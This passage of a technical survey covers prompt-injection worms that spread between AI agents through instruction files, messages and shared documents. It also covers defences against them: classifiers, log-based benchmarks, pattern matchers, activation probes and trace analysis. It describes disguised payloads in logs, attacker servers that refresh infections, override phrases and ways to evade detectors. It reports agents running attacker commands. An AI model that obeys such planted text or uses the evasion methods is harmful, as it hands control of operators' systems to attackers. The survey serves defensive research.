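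Zhang and colleagues also found agents that spread the attack without showing its harmful effects. When the researchers restricted which shell commands the agents could run, none of the attacker's commands ran, but 75% of agents still saved the attack and 70% still passed it on. A monitor that checked only for harmful commands would have missed these agents. The attack stopped when every tool ran in a temporary container, because changes to the instruction file disappeared with the container. None of the 50 user backups and active configurations the researchers found on GitHub had this setting enabled.

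### Mind Viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an attack stays equally infectious as it moves from agent to agent. The first agent carries the attack in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit and which becomes part of its standing instructions. This agent talks separately with a fixed number of clean agents. A judging model then checks whether each clean agent has saved both the attack and directions for passing it on.

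The newly infected agents lose their conversation history but keep their files, then meet the next group of clean agents. The share of each group that becomes infected is the infection rate for that generation. The researchers keep the number of meetings fixed because following every infected agent would soon require too many conversations.

An outbreak can grow even when the infection rate is below 100%. If each infected agent meets k clean agents and infects each one with probability p, it infects k × p agents on average. The outbreak grows when k × p is more than 1.

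A diagram in the paper uses p = 0.16 as an example, not as a result. At that value, an infected agent needs 1/0.16 = 6.25 contacts to infect one other agent on average. With six contacts, it infects 0.96 others on average, and the number of new infections per generation falls by about a third after ten generations. With seven contacts, the average is 1.12, and new infections per generation roughly triple over the same period.

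Papadopoulos and colleagues measured higher rates for attacks that made agents perform an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown install script. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later agents that had saved the attack in SOUL.md infected 55%, while those that had saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they didn't pass it on. Since 88% of infected agents saved the attack in SOUL.md, later generations infected about 50% on average. At that rate, an outbreak would grow if each agent met more than two others.

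The tests behind these rates favoured the attacker. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the attacks and kept the versions that spread best, and most tests used two models chosen partly because they were easier to infect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't necessarily safer.

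A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to SOUL.md, made agents almost immune, even after the researchers searched for attacks that could overcome it. Written rules were less effective in the AgentWorm tests. The strictest one told agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or add-on, and it cut the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. The two experiments used different models, wording and delivery methods, so operators would need to test a warning on their own system before relying on it.

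### Share-Borne AI Virus

In a third experiment, from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants could not contact one another. The experiment covered 36 simulated settings, including customer support and software engineering, with 3 to 12 people in each. Each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants read, edited and wrote files for their users, and the users shared the files. At the start, one file contained the attack.

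The experiment distinguishes two degrees of infection. In a goal infection, an assistant's memory retains what the attacker wants, such as keeping the alerts for a certain account muted. In a full infection, the memory also retains enough of the instructions to pass the attack on. Each of four models ran twice in every setting.

| Model | Assistants with goal infection | Assistants with full infection | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
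|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 76% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about a quarter of assistants kept the goal but lost the instructions for spreading it, often by rewording them. In attacks designed to spread an ideology, Papadopoulos and colleagues sometimes found that the ideology faded after several hops while agents kept passing on the instructions to spread it. A monitor that searches for a known harmful goal could therefore miss a message that still carries instructions to spread, and one that searches only for those instructions could miss an agent that has already adopted the goal.

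The researchers summarise how far an attack travels with a survival formula:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

The chance that an attack reaches at least hop h is S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1), where p is the chance that an attack that has reached one hop goes on to reach the next. The exponent is h−1 because S(1) already covers the first hop. If S(1) = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the attack has a 40% chance of reaching hop two, 20% of reaching hop three, 10% of reaching hop four and 5% of reaching hop five.

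This p describes the whole outbreak, whereas p in the growth rule from *Mind Viruses* is the chance of infection in a single meeting. Because this p already reflects how many people read the infected files, multiplying it by the number of contacts would count those contacts twice.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers estimated p at 0.71. With that value, the formula predicts that 29% of attacks would reach hop four, compared with 24% in the actual runs. Part of the gap is because the estimate allows for runs that ended while the attack might still have been spreading. This adjustment matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 runs ended that way, so its estimated p of 0.98 depends heavily on extrapolation.

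All these results also depend on a server that the attacker controls. The attack instructs each assistant to upload every new file to this server, which adds a fresh copy of the attack and returns the file. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent files there. The fresh copy restores any of the attack's wording that the assistant has lost, but the uploads create outbound connections that a network monitor could record or block.

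Without the server, the attack spread much less. In a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fully infected 21% of assistants. It reached hop one in 38% of runs, hop two in 30% and hop three in 12%. The chance of reaching the next hop therefore fell from 79% after the first hop to 40% after the second, which a formula with a constant p can't describe. The main cause was that assistants with the attack in memory often left it out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

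In one run of larger simulations with 30 assistants and the server in place, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections, directly or through later hops. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak, because the next person to open the file could have restarted it.

Attacks with security-related goals, such as muting alerts or weakening a firewall, spread less well. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs reaching hop four fell from 24% to 8%. The researchers needed 4,002 test runs to find wording that spread reliably with Luna, compared with 109 for GPT-OSS-120B. But the model calls for the Luna runs cost only about $199, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

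### Evidence outside the laboratory

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 prominent attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which involved lateral movement, the spread of an attack from the first point of compromise to other agents, users, applications or systems. They found it in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

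The increase doesn't mean that 38% of real attacks now spread, because the researchers selected well-known cases, many of which were demonstrations by security researchers. Their definition of spreading is also broad. Three of the latest eight cases involve an agent misusing permissions it already had, and only two involve attacks that copy themselves. The one case they label as spreading from agent to agent is a research demonstration from 2024.

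Evidence of attacks spreading on public networks of agents is also limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no text-only attack that kept spreading through posts. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the attack. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

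The three spread experiments resemble a production cloud application even less. The AgentWorm agents ran on one physical machine and communicated through a simulated channel. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, where agents also have other messages to process and people may notice a suspicious request. Many agents in *Mind Viruses* had no other task, and those with coding tasks often failed to pass the attack on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers scheduled which files each assistant would read and made sure the attack could reach everyone.

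None of the three measured spread through service calls, or tested agents running under Kubernetes service accounts amid normal microservice traffic. The AIOpsDoom tests used microservice applications, but they ended when a single agent recommended the attacker's repair. The infection rates above therefore can't be used to predict how far an attack would travel through the shop. Its operators could roughly estimate k by counting the agents that read the same ticket queue, but they would have to measure p on their own agents.

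## Detecting malicious instructions in the text an agent reads

A prompt injection reaches an agent as text, whether it starts an attack or spreads one from another agent through delegation or shared storage. The most direct defence is to check that text before the model reads it. The usual tool is a classifier, a small model trained on attacks and harmless text to score how likely each prompt or tool response is to contain an injection.

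### Where the classifier sits and what it costs

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a typical arrangement using Meta's Prompt Guard 2. After each tool call, the agent's code sends the response to the classifier. If the safety score is below 0.5, the code replaces the whole response with a notice that it has omitted the data. Otherwise, the response enters the context unchanged. In the shop, a false alarm on one log line would hide every line that the search returned. AIOpsShield, by contrast, removes only the outsiders' text, and does so without checking whether it is malicious.

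The agent has to wait for the detector's verdict, which lengthens every step, but a small classifier adds little delay. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports a median of about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a classifier with 142 million parameters. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed larger guards that review each proposed tool call, alongside an agent running GPT-5.5 that took 3.75 seconds per step on its own. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, added 0.15 seconds and returned only "safe" or "unsafe". The paper's own guard added 1.57 seconds because it also writes out its reasons and sometimes a question for the operator.

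Cloud providers sell classifiers of this kind as part of their "guardrails", but the products don't all check the same text. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan tool responses for hidden instructions and either block or annotate them. This scanning is still in preview and available only for agents. Google Cloud's Model Armor can screen MCP tool calls and responses, but only for servers on a supported list.

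Amazon Bedrock Guardrails checks the prompt before the model runs and the answer afterwards. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that this check doesn't cover data fetched by tools, and provides code that sends each tool result to the guardrail separately. Developers can also tag the parts of a prompt that need checking. In an example from AWS, the filter for prompt attacks examines only the text tagged as the user's input. An agent could therefore read unchecked logs even when its operator has turned on a guardrail.

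### LogJack

Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, built *LogJack* to test both agents and guardrails on cloud logs. It contains 42 planted texts stored in real AWS resources: application logs, error reports, build output, audit records and logs from small cloud functions. Thirty-two are attacks, and six of those try to make the agent run the attacker's code. The other ten are harmless controls with realistic errors. Some controls test whether a model will rerun old commands by describing resolved incidents and listing the commands that fixed them.

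Malicious instructions are hard to detect mostly because they are disguised. One payload reports a permission error and cites an invented procedure, "SOP-2847", which supposedly calls for giving the application's account much broader permissions. GPT-4o followed this payload in all five trials, though it resisted an obvious one marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five.

The agent could read the resources and issue AWS and shell commands. Shah's test program intercepted the commands so that none took effect, and it ended a trial at the first dangerous one. Shah compared three standing prompts:

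- The active prompt said that the agent could investigate and fix problems.
- The passive prompt added an instruction not to execute any fixes.
- The encouraged prompt told the agent to execute a fix as soon as it identified one.

Each of the eight models received every payload five times under each prompt, which gave 160 attack trials and 50 control trials for each combination of model and prompt. The table shows the results for the active prompt.

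| Model | Ran the attacker's command verbatim | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one on harmless controls | Identified the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
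| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Six of the eight models ran the attacker's code in at least some trials. Neither Claude model did so under any prompt.

The passive prompt sharply reduced verbatim execution, to 30.0% for Llama, 1.9% for Gemini, 0.6% for Opus and Qwen, and zero for the other four. The dangerous commands on harmless controls also disappeared. But an agent under this prompt can't repair anything, and *LogJack* counts only commands, so a trial would count as safe even if the agent put the attacker's repair in its written report, as the agents in the AIOpsDoom tests did.

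Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the attacker's command, but it issued a dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials (19.4%). Shah explains that the model composed these commands itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault, under the influence of the planted text. The controls support this explanation, because Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 harmless trials. However, Shah used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands, such as changes to permissions or access to credentials. Some of the 31 commands may therefore have been reasonable, and others may have been reworded versions of the attacker's. The result shows that planted text changed what Sonnet did, but not how often an attacker would have succeeded.

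Opus's overall rate of dangerous commands was no higher with attacks than with harmless controls, but 14 of its 25 dangerous commands in the attack trials were exact copies of the attacker's. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in a third way. It identified one payload as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to, but it ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

Shah also passed the payloads through four guardrails, which recorded their results without blocking anything. Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, the one containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's open classifier flagged one, along with one harmless control. The AWS guardrail has no score because it didn't inspect tool results.

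The guardrails detected the same payloads once Shah removed the log formatting, although the paper gives no counts for that comparison. Shah argues that timestamps, severity levels and service names make an attack look like routine operational text. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its vulnerability reward programme doesn't cover ways around its guardrails.

Shah tested the eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the newest model came out in early 2026, so the individual rates are a poor guide to current models. In June, Dingeto and Leeney tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 215 scenarios involving business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Attack success rates ranged from 32% against Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

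Some of these attacks succeeded against Sonnet, although no verbatim commands did, probably because these attacks alter a task that the user requested. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email an account summary to the account's owner. A planted note in the customer record gives a different address for such summaries, and the agent uses it. The absolute success rates are likely too high, since the researchers preselected scenarios using another Claude model, allowed up to five attempts and counted partial successes.

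### Detectors depend on the form of their training data

The problem is wider than log formatting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen downloadable detectors on the kind of text that tools return to agents. Two of the test sets came from simulated agent environments: AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel booking, and τ-bench, which covers customer service. To get outputs known to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model. He then planted attacks, replayed the calls, and labelled any output that changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers.

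The table gives results for five of the detectors. The false positive rates are for each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless cases.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
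| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which accounts for its high score on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. This didn't help PIGuard detect them. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Horizon-Labs had trained on tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the training sets he searched. Training a detector on attacks in the kind of text it will check apparently matters more than training it on the particular attacks.

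The same dependence produces false alarms. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that read "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Since an agent reads several outputs per task, these errors accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags each output with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n outputs is:

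1 − (1 − f)^n

AgentDojo's tasks averaged 3.5 outputs. With a false positive rate of f = 0.301, the formula predicts false alarms in 71% of tasks, close to the 69% that Liu measured. Even at a 1% false positive rate, an operations agent that reads 50 tool responses during an incident has about a 40% chance of losing at least one to a false alarm.

Training a classifier on tool responses appears to help a great deal. Dingeto and Leeney trained one on responses from their benchmark, and it cut the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three vulnerable models, with no false alarms on their realistic harmless data. It also worked against attacks written by models that were not used to produce its training data. However, they say the attacks share surface features, such as fake audit markers, and an attacker who avoided those might evade the classifier more often. Both researchers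 work for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software.

Another option is to show a general-purpose model the user's request and the tool output, and ask whether the output is meant to make the agent do something else. Liu found that two such judges detected between 54% and 78% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best classifiers. Such a judge would probably have difficulty detecting the AIOpsDoom text, because it offers the agent what its user wants, a cause and a repair.

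None of Liu's test sets consists of cloud logs, so Horizon-Labs' high scores may not carry over to such logs. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew which detector was in use could adapt to it, so Liu treats his detection rates as upper bounds.

### Patterns, paraphrases and writing style

Many open-source tools also search for known attack wording, such as "ignore previous instructions", using text-matching rules called regular expressions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested 26 such rule-based detectors from his own tool, prompt-shield, on three public collections containing 8,276 attacks in total. They caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions, but only about 37% of subtle indirect injections.

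Munirathinam then added two techniques from other fields. One adapts a method that biologists use to find related genes despite mutations. It compares the input with 187 known attack phrases, adding three points for a matching word and two for a synonym, and subtracting one for an unrelated word or a gap. This way, "disregard every prior directive" can match "ignore all previous instructions". The other technique looks for a sudden change in writing style, on the theory that an injected document has two authors. It compares neighbouring passages on features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters.

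| Test set | Technique added to the rules | Attacks caught, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, mostly paraphrased attacks | Phrase alignment | 1 and 14 of 60 | 0 and 0 of 56 |
| NotInject, harmless text only | Phrase alignment | – | 3 and 13 of 339 |
| AgentDojo | Phrase alignment | 17 and 18 of 35 | 11 and 14 of 97 |
| Munirathinam's synthetic documents | Style change | 24 and 30 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 50 |

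Phrase alignment raised the F1 score on deepset from 0.033 to 0.378, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). But it also raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that use words common in attacks. On AgentDojo, the closest of these sets to an agent's real input, it detected one more attack but raised three more false alarms, and F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.537.

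The style detector's perfect result was on synthetic documents that Munirathinam had designed knowing what the detector measured. Their attacks were commands in capital letters amid calm business prose. He then generated 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained attacks in the same tone as the surrounding text. On its own, the style detector caught none of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. Munirathinam describes this as a fall in F1 from 1.000 to 0.000, which overstates the change, because only the perfect score included the 26 rule-based detectors. With the rules and phrase alignment added, the system caught 22 of the 30.

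Attackers who know how these techniques work can avoid them. Phrase alignment caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after Munirathinam replaced the key words in the attacks with synonyms that weren't on the technique's list. The style detector skips any text shorter than 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), which includes many log messages, so it misses short attacks.

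Prompt-shield also has a defence against attackers who keep adjusting their wording. It counts the inputs from each source that score just below the alarm threshold, and temporarily lowers the threshold for a source that sends too many. In a test with a threshold of 0.70, the tool let through ten inputs scoring 0.65, then blocked an eleventh from the same source that scored 0.63. This resembles David C's advice to watch for failed attempts. However, an attacker who sends each attempt from a different address would look like many separate sources.

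### Reading the model's internal signals

A text classifier sees only the words. An operator who runs an open model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing those words. The simplest detector of this type is a linear probe, the kind that Dong and colleagues trained to detect exposure to an injection:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that z is high for inputs that contain an injection and low for the rest. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds only a small calculation. With 256 training examples, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on attacks and tasks that were not in its training data.

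Operators who rent a closed model can't see its activations, but they might be able to monitor it with a small open model. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B transcripts produced by other models. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected exposure to malicious instructions about as well as each of those models' own probes did.

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors that use a model's internal signals, testing them on both a Qwen and a Gemma model. Every prompt, whether harmless or an attack, gave the model a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by a block marked as external content. If the layouts had differed, a detector could have scored well by learning the layout of the attack prompts.

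GPT-5.6 Luna made two independent judgments of whether each response had followed the attack. Disagreements and unclear cases went to a further review. Qwen followed 800 of its 2,000 attacks, and Gemma followed 569. These counts don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked. The table gives the AUROC for all attacks and for the successful ones alone.

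| Detector | What it looks for | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injected prompt at its last token | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.935 | 0.821 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.711 | 0.519 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that the model represents like system instructions | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
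| Exposure probe of Dong and colleagues | Exposure to an injection, just before the answer | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.683 | 0.855 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the original task | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.887 |

The overall score is an average of the scores on successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. On Gemma, 72% of the attacks failed. PIShield detected those with an AUROC of 0.980, which gave it the best overall score by a wide margin. Attention Tracker was better at detecting the successful attacks. An operator who chose a detector by its overall score would therefore pick PIShield, which is less suited to finding a hijacked agent.

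Gupta and Tembey suggest that an explicit attack is easy for a detector to recognise and for the model to refuse, while a subtler one is harder to recognise and has more influence on the model. Attention Tracker may do well on successful attacks because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length or attack type could also explain the pattern. Similarly, in BASIS, a study by Qin and colleagues that they cite, a score that detected the presence of an injection with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained directly on success reached 0.953.

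The exposure probe scored lower in Gupta and Tembey's test than the 0.934 to 0.979 that Dong and colleagues measured. It may have the same weakness as the text classifiers when the input changes form, but the score may also be lower because Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods to fit their test. They tested only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and they set no alarm thresholds, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how many false alarms to expect. J-Lens also uses activations from the response, so it can't stop the model from starting to answer.

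Dong and colleagues also tested whether their probe could prevent attacks. When the probe's score is high, their system inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning and leaves the tool response in place. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B, and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. A false alarm does less damage than one from a blocking classifier, because the agent keeps the data.

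### A million tool responses

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read a million tool responses, of which 100 are malicious. The company uses a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is better than most of the detectors Liu tested. It would catch about 95 of the malicious responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
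- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Only about one alert in 106 flags an attack. If a person spends two minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes 336 hours. If the detector blocks responses automatically, the agents lose 9,999 harmless ones, some of which they may need to diagnose a fault. Microsoft advises customers with too many false positives to switch Prompt Shields from blocking to annotating, which preserves the data but lets the attacks through.

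For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless response in 10,500. The tests described here are too small to establish a rate that low. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless agent outputs in Liu's tests. But when a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 0.16%, or about 1,600 false alerts per million responses.

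A company can make a weak detector more useful by waiting to see what the agent does next, as detectors that examine whole sessions do. Suppose the agent tries to change a running system after only one in a hundred false alarms. If the company requires human approval only for those changes, its staff would review about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and they would still see every flagged attack in which the agent tries to make a change.

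## Detecting attacks from the sequence of tool calls and service requests

A monitor can check the tools an agent calls and the requests those calls send to other services, instead of the text the agent reads. An attacker can reword a planted sentence in many ways, but the attack on the shop still requires a call that scales checkout to zero.

### How a trace links work across services

Cloud applications already record requests to find out why some are slow or fail. The record of one request across services is a trace, and each timed step in it is a span. The first service to handle a request creates a trace identifier, a long random number, and passes it on with every request it sends to another service. Each service writes a span containing the trace identifier, the span's own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span for the step that requested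 the work. The services send their spans separately to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

An agent's run fits the same format. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a tree with the whole run at the top and a child span for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a widely used format for telemetry. In the shop, the operations agent's trace might look like this:

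| Span | Parent | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the operator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's run | None | Duration | – |
| Each model call | Agent's run | Model name, token counts, duration | Standing instructions, messages, answer |
| Log search | Agent's run | Tool name, duration | Search terms, log lines returned |
| Scaling call | Agent's run | Tool name, duration | The argument zero, the result |
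| Tool server's work | Scaling call | Duration, any error | Content of the request |

The customer's failed order has a separate trace, because the delivery note reached the agent through the log store and not through a request.

The last row of the table appears in the agent's trace only if the agent sends the trace identifier with its MCP request and the tool server uses it. OpenTelemetry has draft rules for this, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that MCP software doesn't necessarily follow them. Without the identifier, the agent's call and the tool server's work look like two unrelated events. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. This is enough for studying performance, but it could leave out the one trace that contains an attack.

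### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for the fields in a span, so that one program can read spans that another wrote. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for each model call to record the type of operation and the model's provider, and recommends adding token counts and the reason the model stopped. For a tool call, it recommends recording the tool's name.

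Software should record prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results only if the operator turns this on, because they are often large and may contain private data. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. By default, the shop's trace would therefore record the agent's call to the scaling tool, but not the delivery note or the number zero.

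The conventions are still marked as in development. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice that they have moved to their own repository. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells an agent gateway, dates the move to June 2026 and says the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Field names may therefore change, and a detector that relies on them would have to change too.

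Software companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added trace export for Claude agents as a public beta in October. Other agent frameworks need their own code to produce the spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), writing this code takes substantial engineering time for each framework, and the project is testing whether AI agents can do much of the work.

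### Turning a session into a graph

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tests how much a detector can learn from tool calls alone. The detector sees the name, arguments and response of every MCP call in a session, but nothing of the model's reasoning. It processes a session in four steps:

1. Each tool call becomes a node in a graph.
2. An edge joins each call to the next one. Further edges mark the flow of data. They join two calls when the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier response, or one of its first five words if that word has more than four characters.
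3. A small language model converts each call's arguments and response into two lists of 384 numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A graph neural network adjusts each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, combines all the nodes into one description of the session, and classifies the session as harmless or attacked.

The detector ignores responses longer than 1,000 characters when it looks for data flow, and it embeds only the first 512 characters of any text. A log search can return far more than that, so the detector might never process the delivery note.

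Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It includes 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the tool arguments, the responses or both. The labels mark this tampering but don't show whether the agent acted on an injection.

Zavrak compared metadata with embeddings of the content as inputs. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of the response, and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from them that changes if they change). On tasks that were absent from training, one graph network scored an AUROC of 0.640 with the metadata and 0.891 with the embeddings. Metadata did poorly because most of these attacks change the content of the calls, not which tools the agent calls. A default OpenTelemetry trace offers mostly this kind of metadata.

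Zavrak gave the same embeddings to several classifiers, some of which had no information about the order of the calls, and found that the edges between calls mattered little.

| Classifier | Uses the edges | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, a graph network | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| GraphSAGE, a graph network | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Plain neural network | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
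| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost, which combines the outputs of many small decision trees, performed best even though it received only the average and maximum of each numeric feature over the session. Those summaries don't preserve the order of the calls, so the useful evidence in this dataset was the text inside the calls rather than their order.

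Even XGBoost would raise about 710 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, which is far too many when attacks are rare. Results were weaker on ATBench, a second dataset with 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. Its sessions use 2,084 tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval, and typically contain only two or three calls. The best classifier on ATBench, another tree ensemble, scored 0.784. It caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

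The detector also works only on finished sessions, because it needs the whole graph. Zavrak recommends it for audits and investigations, not for blocking attacks. In the shop, it would flag the attack only after checkout had gone down.

### Random splits and repeated tasks

Researchers often split a dataset at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the rest. RAS-Eval has 4,402 sessions but only 80 tasks, or about 55 sessions per task, so a random split puts nearly every task in both parts. A detector can then score well by memorizing the tasks. Zavrak measured this effect by training the same graph network, GAT, with a random split and with a split that keeps all sessions of a task in the same part.

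| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

A detector that uses only metadata, and so needs no private content, is not much better than guessing on unseen tasks, although it looks workable with a random split. The hash of the arguments may explain part of the drop, because sessions on the same task often use identical arguments, and a detector can memorise their hashes but can't apply them to a new task.

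The stricter test also has a weakness, because a fifth of 80 tasks is only 16. The metadata score had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three repetitions, so 0.640 is a rough estimate.

The same problem occurs in detecting attacks on ordinary microservices. In *Can Graph-Based Microservice Performance Detection Be Used for Microservice Intrusion Detection?*, Ma (2026) collected requests to a small online shop over 50 experimental runs. A random split put requests from the same run in both training and test data. When Ma held out whole runs instead, a graph network's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal traffic and each of five kinds of attack) fell from 0.911 to 0.777. The score of a random forest, also a tree ensemble, barely changed, from 0.983 to 0.980.

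Neither stricter split tests a new kind of attack. Ma used the same attack scripts in every run, and Zavrak's held-out tasks used the same three types of tampering as the training tasks. Scores would probably be lower against an attacker who used a different method.

### Eight models and one target

RAS-Eval has another flaw that could inflate the scores. Eight models produced the harmless sessions, but every attack targeted just one, glm-4-flash. A detector might learn to recognise how glm-4-flash writes tool arguments and classify that style as an attack. Such a detector could not distinguish attacks from harmless sessions at a company whose agents all run on the same model.

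Zavrak tested whether the detectors might be recognizing glm-4-flash instead of attacks by training a classifier to pick out that model's sessions among the harmless ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, but it used only metadata. The high-scoring detectors read the content, including arguments the model wrote, so they could still be recognizing the model. A better test would compare harmless and attacked sessions from glm-4-flash alone, but Zavrak had too few harmless sessions from that model.

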